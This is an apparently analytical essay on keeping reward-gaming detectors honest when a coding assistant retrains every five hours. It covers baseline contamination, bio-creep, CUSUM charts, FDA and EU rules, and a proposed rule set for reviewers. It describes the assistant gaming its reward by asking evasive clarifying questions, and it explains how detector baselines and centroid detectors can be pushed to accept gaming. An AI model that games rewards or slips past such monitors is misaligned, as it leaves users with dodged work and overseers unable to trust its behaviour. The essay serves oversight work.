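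An operator who renews the baseline at every update or keeps a rolling window has to choose which episodes to admit. Admitting every episode that the current detector doesn't flag tends to keep out honest work that uses new skills. Suppose 5% of episodes are gamed and the detector misses a fifth of them. Another 5% are honest but use a new skill, and the detector flags 90% of those. The rest are familiar honest work, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 episodes, the filter admits 8,550 familiar ones, 100 gamed ones and 50 that use the new skill, so it adds twice as many gamed episodes to the baseline as new-skill episodes.

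A drift test fires when recent data differ from a reference by more than chance would explain. Gaming is a kind of drift, so it can set off the test if it spreads quickly enough. An operator who responds by renewing the baseline will then include the gaming in it.

Under the last policy, the operator uses the first baseline to test the renewed one. A detector fitted to the new examples should still flag the reward gaming that reviewers have already confirmed, and still accept the honest work from January. The operator can't also use the first baseline to flag individual outputs, because the detector would then flag new skills as often as if nobody had renewed the baseline.

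### How gaming accumulates

A simple model shows how quickly gaming can build up in a baseline. Let *c*(*t*) be the contamination after *t* renewals, *r* the share of the baseline that each renewal replaces, and *a* the gamed share of the newly admitted examples. Then

*c*(*t*+1) = (1 − *r*)·*c*(*t*) + *r*·*a*

If the detector chooses what to admit, *a* depends on the gaming rate *g* in live traffic, the share *m* of gaming that the detector misses, and its false-alarm rate *f*:

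*a* = *g*·*m* / (*g*·*m* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*))

With *g* at 5%, *m* at 20% and *f* at 5%, 10,000 episodes include 500 gamed ones, of which 100 pass. Of the 9,500 honest episodes, 9,025 pass. So *a* is 100 out of 9,125, or about 1.1%.

Contamination levels off at *a*, and the share replaced affects only how fast it gets there. If the operator starts with a clean set and replaces a quarter of it every week, contamination passes 1% in week 9. If the operator replaces the whole set at once, contamination reaches 1.1% immediately. A slightly better detector, with a miss rate of 18%, would keep contamination just below 1% permanently.

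These rates probably won't stay fixed in a live loop, because training rewards the gaming that the detector misses, and contamination makes the detector miss more. The next table illustrates both effects, using invented strengths. Each week, training multiplies the odds of gaming by 1 + *m*/2, and each percentage point of contamination adds five points to the miss rate.

| Week | Gaming rate | Miss rate | Contamination | Contamination if the rates stayed fixed |
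|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 25% | 1.02% | 0.75% |
| 8 | 12% | 31% | 2.3% | 0.99% |
| 12 | 20% | 46% | 5.2% | 1.06% |
| 16 | 42% | 100% | 17% | 1.08% |

Contamination passes the 1% limit in week 4 and rises rapidly after about week 12. By week 16 the detector misses every gamed episode. These dates would differ at other strengths. For the first month the two versions look almost the same, so an operator who watched only contamination would have little warning.

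If the operator never renewed the baseline in this example, gaming would still reach about 19% of traffic by week 16, because training would keep rewarding the fifth of the gaming that the detector misses. But the detector would still flag the other four-fifths, so the operator could see the problem growing.

The runaway also depends on gaming spreading through live traffic. If *g* stayed at 5%, contamination couldn't exceed 5.2% even if the detector missed every case of gaming. An operator who renews the baseline therefore needs an estimate of *g* that doesn't come from the detector, which means reviewing some of the episodes it didn't flag.

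Verification lowers the ceiling. If an outside check catches 80% of the gaming that the detector misses, *a* falls from 1.1% to 0.22% at the original rates. This assumes that the check and the detector miss different things. If both miss dodges on ambiguous-looking requests, the check reduces *a* by much less.

### Why small declines add up

Drug development has the same problem, which statisticians call "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If every new drug only has to come close to the last one approved, the approved drugs can get steadily worse.

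Software makes creep easier because updating it takes little effort. Suppose each update may score up to 0.1 points below the version before it. At one update every five hours, a 30-day month has 144 updates, so the rule permits a total decline of 14.4 points. If the operator instead compares each update with a fixed version, the total permitted decline stays at 0.1 points.

The 14.4 points are an upper limit, and a good test would reject most updates that came close to the margin. With a standard test large enough to pass an unchanged model 80% of the time, an update that lost 0.05 points would pass about a third of the time. If every proposed update lost that much, about 50 would pass in a month, and the model would lose about 2.5 points.

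Such a test also needs an impractical number of labelled cases. If two versions get different results on 2.5% of cases, enforcing a margin of 0.1 points takes about 155,000 labelled cases. A one-point margin takes only about 1,550, which is probably closer to what an operator could obtain. But a one-point margin against the previous version hardly limits the total change over 144 updates.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated creep in software that diagnoses patients. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

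In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which of the two measures got worse. Each step was acceptable on its own, but two steps in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for the first 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

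| Rule for approving an update | Final specificity, steady decline | Final specificity, alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Model became uninformative | 0.712 |
| Acceptable next to the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Acceptable next to the first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Acceptable next to every approved version, with an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| The same, with a budget that grows after proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |
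| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |

When the proposals got steadily worse, comparing each one with the last approved version lost about seven points, even though only about nine updates passed. Comparing with the first version prevented nearly all of that loss, but it did badly on the alternating proposals. The first model was poor, so most later ones were acceptable by comparison, and about 42 updates passed, including many that undid earlier gains.

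Comparing updates with a fixed version limits how far the model can fall below that version, but doesn't protect later improvements. Suppose the coding assistant improves by ten points between January and March, then loses all ten in April. Every April update would still pass a comparison with the January version. Feng and colleagues' more cautious rules avoid this by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so the standard rises as the model improves.

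Approving updates cautiously slows improvement somewhat. In a simulation where the developer retrained the model on growing amounts of data, specificity averaged 0.928 over the whole run when the policy approved every update and 0.858 under the error-budget rules. The final models were almost equally good, with specificity between 0.954 and 0.958. With no updates, specificity stayed at 0.688.

These simulations measured accuracy against true diagnoses, but an operator looking for gaming has no measure that reliable. If the operator used the reward instead, every rule in the table would approve versions that game it. The operator has to compare versions on labelled behaviour, such as how often each one dodges a set of requests that need no clarification.

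Creep can affect the detector as well. Suppose a monthly renewal passes if it lowers the share of confirmed dodges that the detector flags by no more than one percentage point. After a year of passing renewals, a detector that used to flag 90% might flag 78%. The operator should therefore compare each renewed baseline with the first one and with the best one since.

### Giving errors a budget

Running 144 drift tests a month at a 5% false-alarm rate produces about seven false alarms, even if the model never changes. An operator who renews the baseline after every alarm would therefore renew a stable model's baseline about every four days, and each renewal would add some undetected gaming to the baseline.

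Each approval test has some chance of passing a bad update. Feng and colleagues limit this risk with an error budget. In their simulations, they capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If the budget is divided evenly, each test can have about a 1.3% chance of a bad approval.

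Lengthening the window reduces how many bad approvals can be expected each month but requires more test cases per update. At five hours per update, a 15-update window lasts about three days, so a budget of 0.2 per window could still allow nearly two bad approvals a month. Spreading 0.2 over all 144 updates in a month would mean testing each update at a 0.14% level, which takes about 2.4 times as many test cases as a 5% level. With an infinite window, used budget is never restored, so approvals eventually stop.

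In Feng and colleagues' other version, a developer gets extra budget when a model proves better than the previous benchmark, so alternating between two equally good models doesn't add any.

Renewing a detector's baseline less often is the easiest way to use less of the error budget. With a monthly budget of 0.2, four renewals a month could each have a 5% chance of error. The loop can still release a checkpoint every five hours, with the detector refitted to each one, while the set of trusted examples changes only once a week.

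Reusing the same test cases adds a less visible error. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 cases at the 10% level, and saw only whether it passed. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. At least one inferior model passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

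An operator could do the same by accident, by adjusting the reward until the new checkpoint passes on January's requests. A simple correction divides the permitted error among all possible tests. Each pass or fail can change what the developer tries next, so 15 rounds allow 32,767 possible tests, and each gets a tiny share of the error. The researchers' better methods carry unused error over to later tests and account for how similar successive models are. On 800 reused cases, the best of these methods approved an average of 5.5 updates out of 15, compared with two under the simple correction.

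Fifteen tests would last Composer about three days, so the operator should reserve some fresh cases for important decisions, such as whether to adopt a new baseline.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical-device regulator requires manufacturers to submit a device for review again if new training data changes its performance significantly from its last registration. Manufacturers manage smaller changes themselves, and these don't move the baseline. This helps prevent many small changes from adding up to a large one unnoticed, but statistical significance is a weak trigger when tests are small. In separate tests of 100 cases each, accuracy could fall from 90% to 83% without a significant difference. A non-inferiority test is safer because the developer has to show that any loss is small.

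Requiring an update to be better isn't enough either. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested an AI agent that decides whether a drug delivers its active substance to the body as a reference drug does. The agent kept revising how it worked, and about a third of the updates introduced entirely new decision rules. It made too many false claims that drugs were equivalent, both without validation and with a simple test of improvement. A method that the paper calls continual validation kept false claims within their limit while the agent became better at recognising drugs that really were equivalent. For the coding assistant, this suggests setting a separate limit on gaming that higher benchmark scores can't offset.

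### Catching a slow shift

A single test looks only at the latest data, so it easily misses a change that grows by a small amount each time. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − μ − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest measurement, μ is its normal value, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*.

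Suppose the January model asks a clarifying question on 15% of test requests, and chance moves this figure by about one point between checkpoints. The operator sets *k* to 0.5 points and *h* to five. Dodging then begins to raise the figure by 0.05 points per checkpoint, far too little to notice from one checkpoint to the next. Ignoring chance variation, *S* stays at zero for the first ten checkpoints, then grows until the alarm sounds at checkpoint 24, five days after the shift began. By then the figure has risen by only 1.2 points. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm roughly once in 900 checkpoints, or about every six months.

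Now suppose the operator replaces μ with the average of the last ten checkpoints. That average trails the current figure by 5.5 checkpoints, so the difference is 0.275 points, which is less than the allowance of 0.5, and *S* keeps returning to zero. After 144 checkpoints the share of questions has risen from 15% to 22%, and the chart has raised no alarm except by chance. Any test like this will miss a slow shift if the reference moves almost as fast as the behaviour.

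*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts for AI in hospitals, and notes that the charts assume the mean and variance before the shift are known. In a simulated warning system for low blood pressure, a change began with patient 30 and a chart raised the alarm at patient 35. The paper advises hospitals to investigate the cause of an alarm before deciding what to correct, because the patients may have changed, or the relationship between their measurements and the outcome may have changed.

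A new library changes the requests that the assistant receives, so the baseline may need examples of it. But if the assistant starts to treat old requests differently, renewing the baseline might hide the problem. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out that true labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use changes in inputs or predictions as a stand-in for performance. Changes in inputs are a poor way to detect gaming, because dodging can spread while users keep making the same requests.

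Acting on alarms can also distort the evidence about them. Feng and colleagues describe a doctor who treats a patient after an AI predicts low blood pressure. If the patient then stays well, the prediction looks wrong, so a more effective system seems to deteriorate faster. The same problem would arise if a coding team repaired every flagged edit before it could cause a bug. If the operator judged the flags by counting later bugs, correct flags would look like false alarms, and the operator might renew the baseline to get rid of them.

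### How far the centre of "normal" can move

Some detectors update themselves. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses how effectively an attacker can manipulate one such detector. It accepts anything within a fixed distance of the centre of its examples, then uses newly accepted examples to recalculate the centre. To make it accept a distant point, an attacker adds examples just inside the boundary, in the direction of that point. Each one pulls the centre a little closer to the point, until the point falls inside the boundary.

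How far examples at the boundary can move the centre depends on their share of the new examples. If the centre is the average of 1,000 examples, replacing a typical one with one at the boundary moves the centre by a thousandth of the radius, and honest examples then pull it back. If a twentieth of the new examples sit at the boundary and the rest are spread around the original centre, the centre settles about 5% of the radius from where it started. If a third sit at the boundary, it settles half a radius away.

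Training could have much the same effect as an attacker who chooses where to place examples, although reward gaming involves no such attacker. If the operator penalises flagged outputs, the gaming that survives falls just inside the boundary. Honest examples offer less protection in a live loop than in this calculation, because their share shrinks as gaming spreads and because honest behaviour also changes.

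### When the world changes as well

Feng and colleagues' error budgets work when the same model stays better over time. In a simulation where the better model kept changing, the cautious policy ended with a specificity of 0.632, while never updating would have given 0.772. A coding assistant could face this problem if the best model for one month's popular tools were the worst for the next month's.

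In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) looked for an approval policy that adapts. In her simulations, no fixed policy did best in every setting. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the data were stable, but poorly when the data changed right after each approval. Her method runs several policies side by side and gives more weight to those with lower recent losses. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, which limits its average loss when every available model is bad.

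Locked models performed worse over time on real data. On ten years of hospital records, a locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while approving every retrained version lowered the average loss to 0.075. On Yelp reviews, the loss of a model trained on the first month rose from 0.85 to 1.15.

The adaptive method needs correct labels for a sample of cases in every period. In a live loop, the easiest substitute would be users' reactions, but the method would then favour quick approval just when gaming was getting the best reactions. The fail-safe is easier to carry over to a live loop. An operator who keeps an older checkpoint ready to serve always has an option with roughly known drawbacks, and doesn't have to renew the baseline just because the current model no longer fits it.

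### A procedure for renewing or rolling back

When alarms accumulate or a scheduled renewal comes due, the operator can work through the following steps:

1. Run January's checkpoint and the current one on both January's requests and recent ones, to find out whether the requests or the model changed.
2. Have reviewers label a sample of flagged episodes and a sample of unflagged ones as honest, gamed or unclear, using evidence other than the reward.
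3. Compare the current model's gaming rate with January's and with the best rate of any approved version since, using margins set in advance.
4. If the current model passes, build a candidate baseline from verified episodes, and check that its estimated contamination is below the limit.
5. Fit a detector to the candidate and test it on confirmed gaming and on honest work. Adopt the candidate only if detection is still within the margin of the first baseline and the best later one.
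6. If the evidence is unclear, keep the old baseline, pause learning and serve the last checkpoint that passed.

Suppose the share of clarifying questions in live traffic has risen from 15% to 22%. On January's requests, the old model asks 15% of the time and the current one 21%. On recent requests, the old model asks 16% of the time. So the change in requests accounts for about one point of the rise, and the change in the model for about six. Reviewers then read 60 cases in which the old model made an edit and the current one asked a question. They find that 45 of the questions were dodges, so the operator should roll the model back.

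If the old model had also asked questions on 22% of recent requests, and the current model had still asked them on 15% of January's, the change in requests would explain the rise. Genuine questions about a new library would then be a good reason to renew the baseline, once reviewers had verified enough of them.

Hospital guidance on this point is thin. Feng, Phillips and colleagues mention revising a model or suspending its use after a substantial decline, but don't give criteria for choosing between them. For reward gaming, reasonable grounds for rolling back the model would be:

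- Confirmed gaming exceeds its limit, and an earlier checkpoint does better on the same requests.
- The model falls outside the margin against the first version or the best approved one, even if it passes next to the previous checkpoint.
- Nobody has explained a serious alarm by a deadline set beforehand.

The model and the baseline need separate rollbacks. Restoring only the model would leave the detector ready to classify the same gaming as normal when it recurs. If contamination has passed its limit, the operator should restore the last clean baseline whether or not the model changes, and set aside every example added since that baseline until someone has checked it. To make this possible, each trusted example needs a date and a checkpoint number.

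Creep has no single update as its cause, so it can be hard to decide how far back to go. A CUSUM chart helps, because the last time *S* was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the shift began. In the example above, that was checkpoint 10, and the alarm came at checkpoint 24. Going back to checkpoint 10 loses about three days of learning. An operator who noticed only in March might have to lose two months of learning, including the legitimate skills the model gained.

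Rolling back doesn't remove the incentive to dodge, so if the operator restarts the loop from checkpoint 10 with the same reward, the dodging will probably return at about the same speed. Cursor changed the reward when Composer began to avoid risky edits, and an operator should also change the reward before letting the model learn again.

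## Setting rules for who may change the baseline

Rolling back days of learning or correcting the reward makes a product look worse for a while. That hurts the team that runs the live update loop, and the same team may well read the detector's alarms. When the detector starts flagging the coding assistant's new questions, that team has to decide whether they are a fault or a new skill, and it can keep the update only if it decides they are a new skill.

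This can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design was supposed to prevent this. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk, and the next review started from that record. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. Her finding is about organisations, but a baseline could drift in much the same way if its own team keeps renewing it with whatever passed last time.

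### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked on a similar problem since at least 2019, because manufacturers want to retrain the AI in medical devices after approval. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

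The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The manufacturer lists each intended change, how often updates will come, and whether software or a person will apply them. The FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates may go. The manufacturer also sets in advance the data, the retraining method, the tests and the criteria for passing them, then assesses the risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps this structure.

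Several of the recommendations concern the baseline directly:

- The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails and the cause lies in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
- Changing the plan generally takes a new submission.
- Some devices win clearance by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a plan, the comparison uses the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can take over as the standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

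So updates don't move the reference. Only a review by someone outside the company does.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device. In one scenario, a retrained model meets this condition and the manufacturer releases it. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before claiming this valuable ability, because the plan didn't specify how to test predictions. Under a similar rule, the coding assistant's new debugging technique would keep raising flags until someone had approved a way to verify it.

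A series of small updates would never trigger a new FDA review if each one stayed within the plan. The updates still couldn't add up to a large decline, because each one must also pass a comparison with the original device. But this comparison covers only the measures named in the plan, so a plan based on the share of edits that users keep would not catch dodging.

Medical devices have an advantage here, because a manufacturer can usually test them against diagnoses made without the model. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop the model, and asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it. The recommendations aren't binding, but breaking an authorised plan can be illegal.

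### How manufacturers have used the plans

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a model that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The manufacturer made the update under an authorised plan, and the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The manufacturer also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any of them. An operator could likewise hold every new version to a fixed overall standard and check it in more detail against the last version.

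Such cases are still uncommon. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 83% described how the manufacturer would make and test changes, and 74% described how it would notify users.

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) reported a plan. If both studies had counted the same things, the other 626 devices in Dabek's study would have had only 15 plans, so the studies probably used different lists of devices or different definitions. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted plans in 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, so use may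 be growing.

None of this shows that the plans would work for a loop that updates every five hours. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers generally lock these models after authorisation. It also explains that waiting for incident reports is a poor substitute for testing, because the FDA's database collects adverse events and a model that slowly gets worse doesn't count as one. An operator who relied on bug reports to reveal evasive questions would have the same problem, because a user who gets a needless question has no broken code to report.

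### A decision rule that runs at every update

AEGIS is an attempt to turn such plans into software. After each round of retraining, it approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it to a clinician for review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the model already in use. An operator needs both because a problem with the new model calls for a different response than a problem with the one in use.

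Afdideh and colleagues tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first model's sensitivity, 0.723, became the fixed reference. Later models could fall at most 0.015 below it, and AEGIS rejected any model below 0.65. When contaminated data lowered a model's sensitivity to 0.702, AEGIS sent it for review, although it was well above the rejection threshold. When corrupted data lowered another's to 0.428, AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the released model, which was failing on the same data.

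An operator copying the design would need to fix two weaknesses that appeared in the run. The first is that the reference never moved up. Sensitivity had risen to 0.753 by the fifth retraining, but a later model could have lost 0.045 of that and still stayed within the tolerance. The second, which is harder to explain, is that AEGIS sent one model for review but approved the next, which had an even lower sensitivity (0.697). An operator should therefore check whether any route to approval skips the comparison with the reference.

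The researchers call the system a proof of concept and say they chose its thresholds only for illustration. Its drift score measures changes in the inputs, such as a different mix of patients. The score perfectly separated batches of 100 or more patients from two hospitals, but it would not detect a change in how a coding assistant treats the same requests.

In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) propose measurements that separate these cases. The measurements split a change in performance into the model's improvement on current data, the shift caused by the data, and how much earlier knowledge the model has kept. A single score that mixes all three would be of little use to a reviewer deciding whether to renew a baseline.

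### What counts as a substantial change in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system complies with the Act. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this assessment itself. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

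Each change is therefore compared with the first assessment rather than the last update, which should help against creep. But Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding changes up, so it's unclear whether 144 small updates in a month could together count as one substantial modification.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it is also unclear how precisely a provider has to describe planned changes. A provider might write that it will retrain its model every five hours on user feedback, within certain accuracy limits. If that description were enough, no update within the limits would trigger a new assessment.

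In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) are more concerned with the changes the Act permits. Retraining can leave a system compliant while changing how far its users should trust it, and people accustomed to the old version may not notice. Telling them about every update would overwhelm them, so the researchers propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, and to whom.

Article 15(4) comes closest to addressing the problem of a baseline that comes to include gaming. For high-risk systems that keep learning, it requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This fits a loop in which rewarded dodges lead to more dodges, although an evasive question may not count as a "biased" output. Either way, the article governs how developers build the system and doesn't trigger a new assessment.

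These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its operator would follow these rules by choice. Ferrario and Hatherley think the Act's approach could serve as a voluntary template for other systems.

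### Rules for general-purpose models

The large models behind many AI products come under separate rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most compute-intensive models, the EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the big developers have their own safety frameworks. Some of the company rules in the table have since been replaced. They are included because they dealt with accumulated changes more explicitly than most laws do.

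| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Would many small updates trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | The case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, or six months pass for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Yes, through the six-month rule |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | Depends on how the developer defines the term |
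| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Largely follows SB 53 after amendment | Probably the same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Among other things, an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Probably not |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | A large jump in capability, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Yes |
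| Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Yes |

SB 53 lets a large developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but requires it to explain in its published framework how it makes that decision. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before, it may never find a substantial modification, however much the model has changed since its last report.

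A time limit avoids this problem because nobody has to notice the change first. A six-month limit can still be slow for a live training loop, which would produce about 880 checkpoints in that time at one update every five hours. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports, and Google DeepMind has also revised its framework since 2024.

All these rules mainly cover severe dangers, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A coding assistant that asked needless questions to protect its reward could satisfy them all. An operator can reuse their triggers but has to add tests for reward gaming.

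Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI expect continual learning to weaken this kind of oversight further. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that is safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour if users poison its data or it accidentally unlearns its safety training. They suggest monitoring after deployment, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

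### Proposals for models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has made the most direct proposals, though it says that none is fully developed. One is the drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from the tested version, which could also serve as a release check. A breach triggers a re-evaluation. What happens next matters to the operator of a detector, because if the current model became the new starting point every time, the bound would slow gradual drift but not stop it.

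The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also wants developers to log what a model learned from deployment, so that investigators can later trace how its behaviour changed. A log is useful only if it is specific. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that EU medical-device documentation needs more than a record that a model "was updated". A developer should state how it changed the model, which parts changed, whether the change is permanent, what data it used and why it made the change. The reason matters because retraining to correct drift has different risks from retraining to specialise in a new task, even when everything else is the same.

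Another idea is to let some components learn while the ones responsible for safety behaviour stay stable. CLaaS already does part of this by training an adapter on top of a fixed model. Fixed weights don't guarantee that the original behaviour survives, though, because the adapter could learn evasive behaviour without changing them. Cursor would have to redesign Composer's loop to separate the two kinds of component.

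The remaining proposals concern outsiders. Under continuous certification, regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would have standing access to the training data, the current weights and how updates change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests that each evaluation report state how long its results remain valid. For Composer at full speed, a strict validity period would be five hours, but it would be more useful to treat the results as valid until the model passes a stated drift limit or a set date arrives, whichever comes first.

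A regulator could also certify the training recipe instead of each model it produces. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes "recipe cards" that state in advance how often a run will miss the recipe's acceptance criteria. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plans explicitly require such a figure. Even if only one run in 1,000 produced a bad checkpoint, a live loop with 144 updates a month would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one that month. The failure rate would also be hard to establish for a live loop, because each run starts from the weights that the last one produced and learns from users who have reacted to the previous model, so gaming could make later runs riskier than the first.

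### Objections

Reassessment can discourage updates altogether. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and expense of new assessments often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell devices with static models. A proposed reform would bring change control plans into EU device law. However, these plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, and developers of innovative devices often can't foresee what changes they will make.

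An operator can keep costs down by using automatic tests for ordinary updates and having people review only baseline renewals and breaches of a limit. Suppose auditors read 150 of the coding assistant's clarifying questions each day and 300 candidate episodes for a weekly renewal. At two minutes each, that takes 45 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might have to update less often.

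Composer learns from sessions that contain users' code, which may be confidential. Standing access would let outsiders see that code, and an archived baseline would keep it for months. The operator could instead build the archive from requests that engineers wrote or that users agreed to share. Outside evaluators could run tests inside the company's systems without taking copies, and the log could record counts and identifiers instead of code. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but they also reduce accuracy somewhat, because users who agree to share their code may not be typical and the model may recognise requests that engineers wrote.

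Restricting who may renew the baseline need not delay urgent changes to the model, such as repairing a broken product or correcting a security flaw that may need a fix within hours. The operator can release the fix immediately and keep the old detector running until the next renewal, while reviewers manually clear the cases it flags. The operator can also roll back without delay to a version that has already passed.

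Operators will also be tempted to save time by letting another AI model approve renewals. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices expects the same independence from language models as from human adjudicators, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). The discussion paper also asks how a supervising AI should be evaluated. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update an AI judge selected. It cites early evidence that judges from different model families make some of the same errors, so a second AI judge may add less protection than it seems to.

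The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the concern that continual testing could leak evaluations into training. The operator can prevent the direct leak by giving evaluators marked accounts whose sessions never reach the training pipeline. The model must not be able to read the mark. Excluding whole accounts should also be safer than filtering by content, which could create the kind of incentive behind Composer's broken tool calls. Results can still leak through the developers, so evaluators should keep some tests secret and replace the ones they have used.

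### A rule set for a five-hour loop

These rules are a synthesis for one deployment, the coding assistant with a checkpoint every five hours. They assume two groups, a product team that runs the loop and reviewers whose pay and targets don't depend on the product's results.

1. **First baseline.** Before the loop starts, the reviewers archive January's checkpoint, the trusted requests with their verified answers, the fitted detector and its thresholds. The product team can't alter the archive, or see the part reserved for tests.
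2. **Release.** Software compares each new checkpoint with January's and with the best one approved since, separately for edits, questions and refusals. If a checkpoint falls outside a margin, the loop logs the failure and keeps serving the last one that passed.
3. **Cumulative limits.** Learning pauses when confirmed gaming or the model's distance from January's passes a set limit. Evaluators from outside the product team then test the model. They may set a new starting point for distance if the movement came from useful learning, but the limit on gaming never moves.
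4. **Renewal.** The product team may propose a new baseline once a week. A reviewer draws the sample, checks it and decides. Without a signature, the old baseline stays.
5. **Log.** The reviewer writes an entry for every renewal, including refused ones.
6. **Rollback.** Any reviewer on duty can restore an earlier checkpoint or baseline without the product team's consent. Learning restarts only when both groups agree that they have dealt with the cause.
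7. **Changes to the rules.** Widening a margin, raising an alarm threshold or moving a limit needs the approval of an executive above both groups, and the outside evaluators receive a copy of the reasons.

Without the last rule, an engineer could bypass the renewal process by raising the alarm threshold to shorten the queue. If reviewers can't keep up, the loop should update less often until they can.

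A log entry for 9 February might record that the product team proposed 300 fixes involving a new library, all from the previous week's checkpoints, and that a reviewer checked every fix and found no gaming. It might also record that the candidate detector flagged 88 of 100 confirmed dodges, compared with 90 for the first baseline, which was within the allowed loss of three. The entry would name the proposer and the reviewer, list every change to the reward or the data filters since the last renewal, and identify the baseline to restore if the decision proves wrong. An investigator in March could then see which examples to remove, and whether the detector had been catching two fewer dodges after every renewal.

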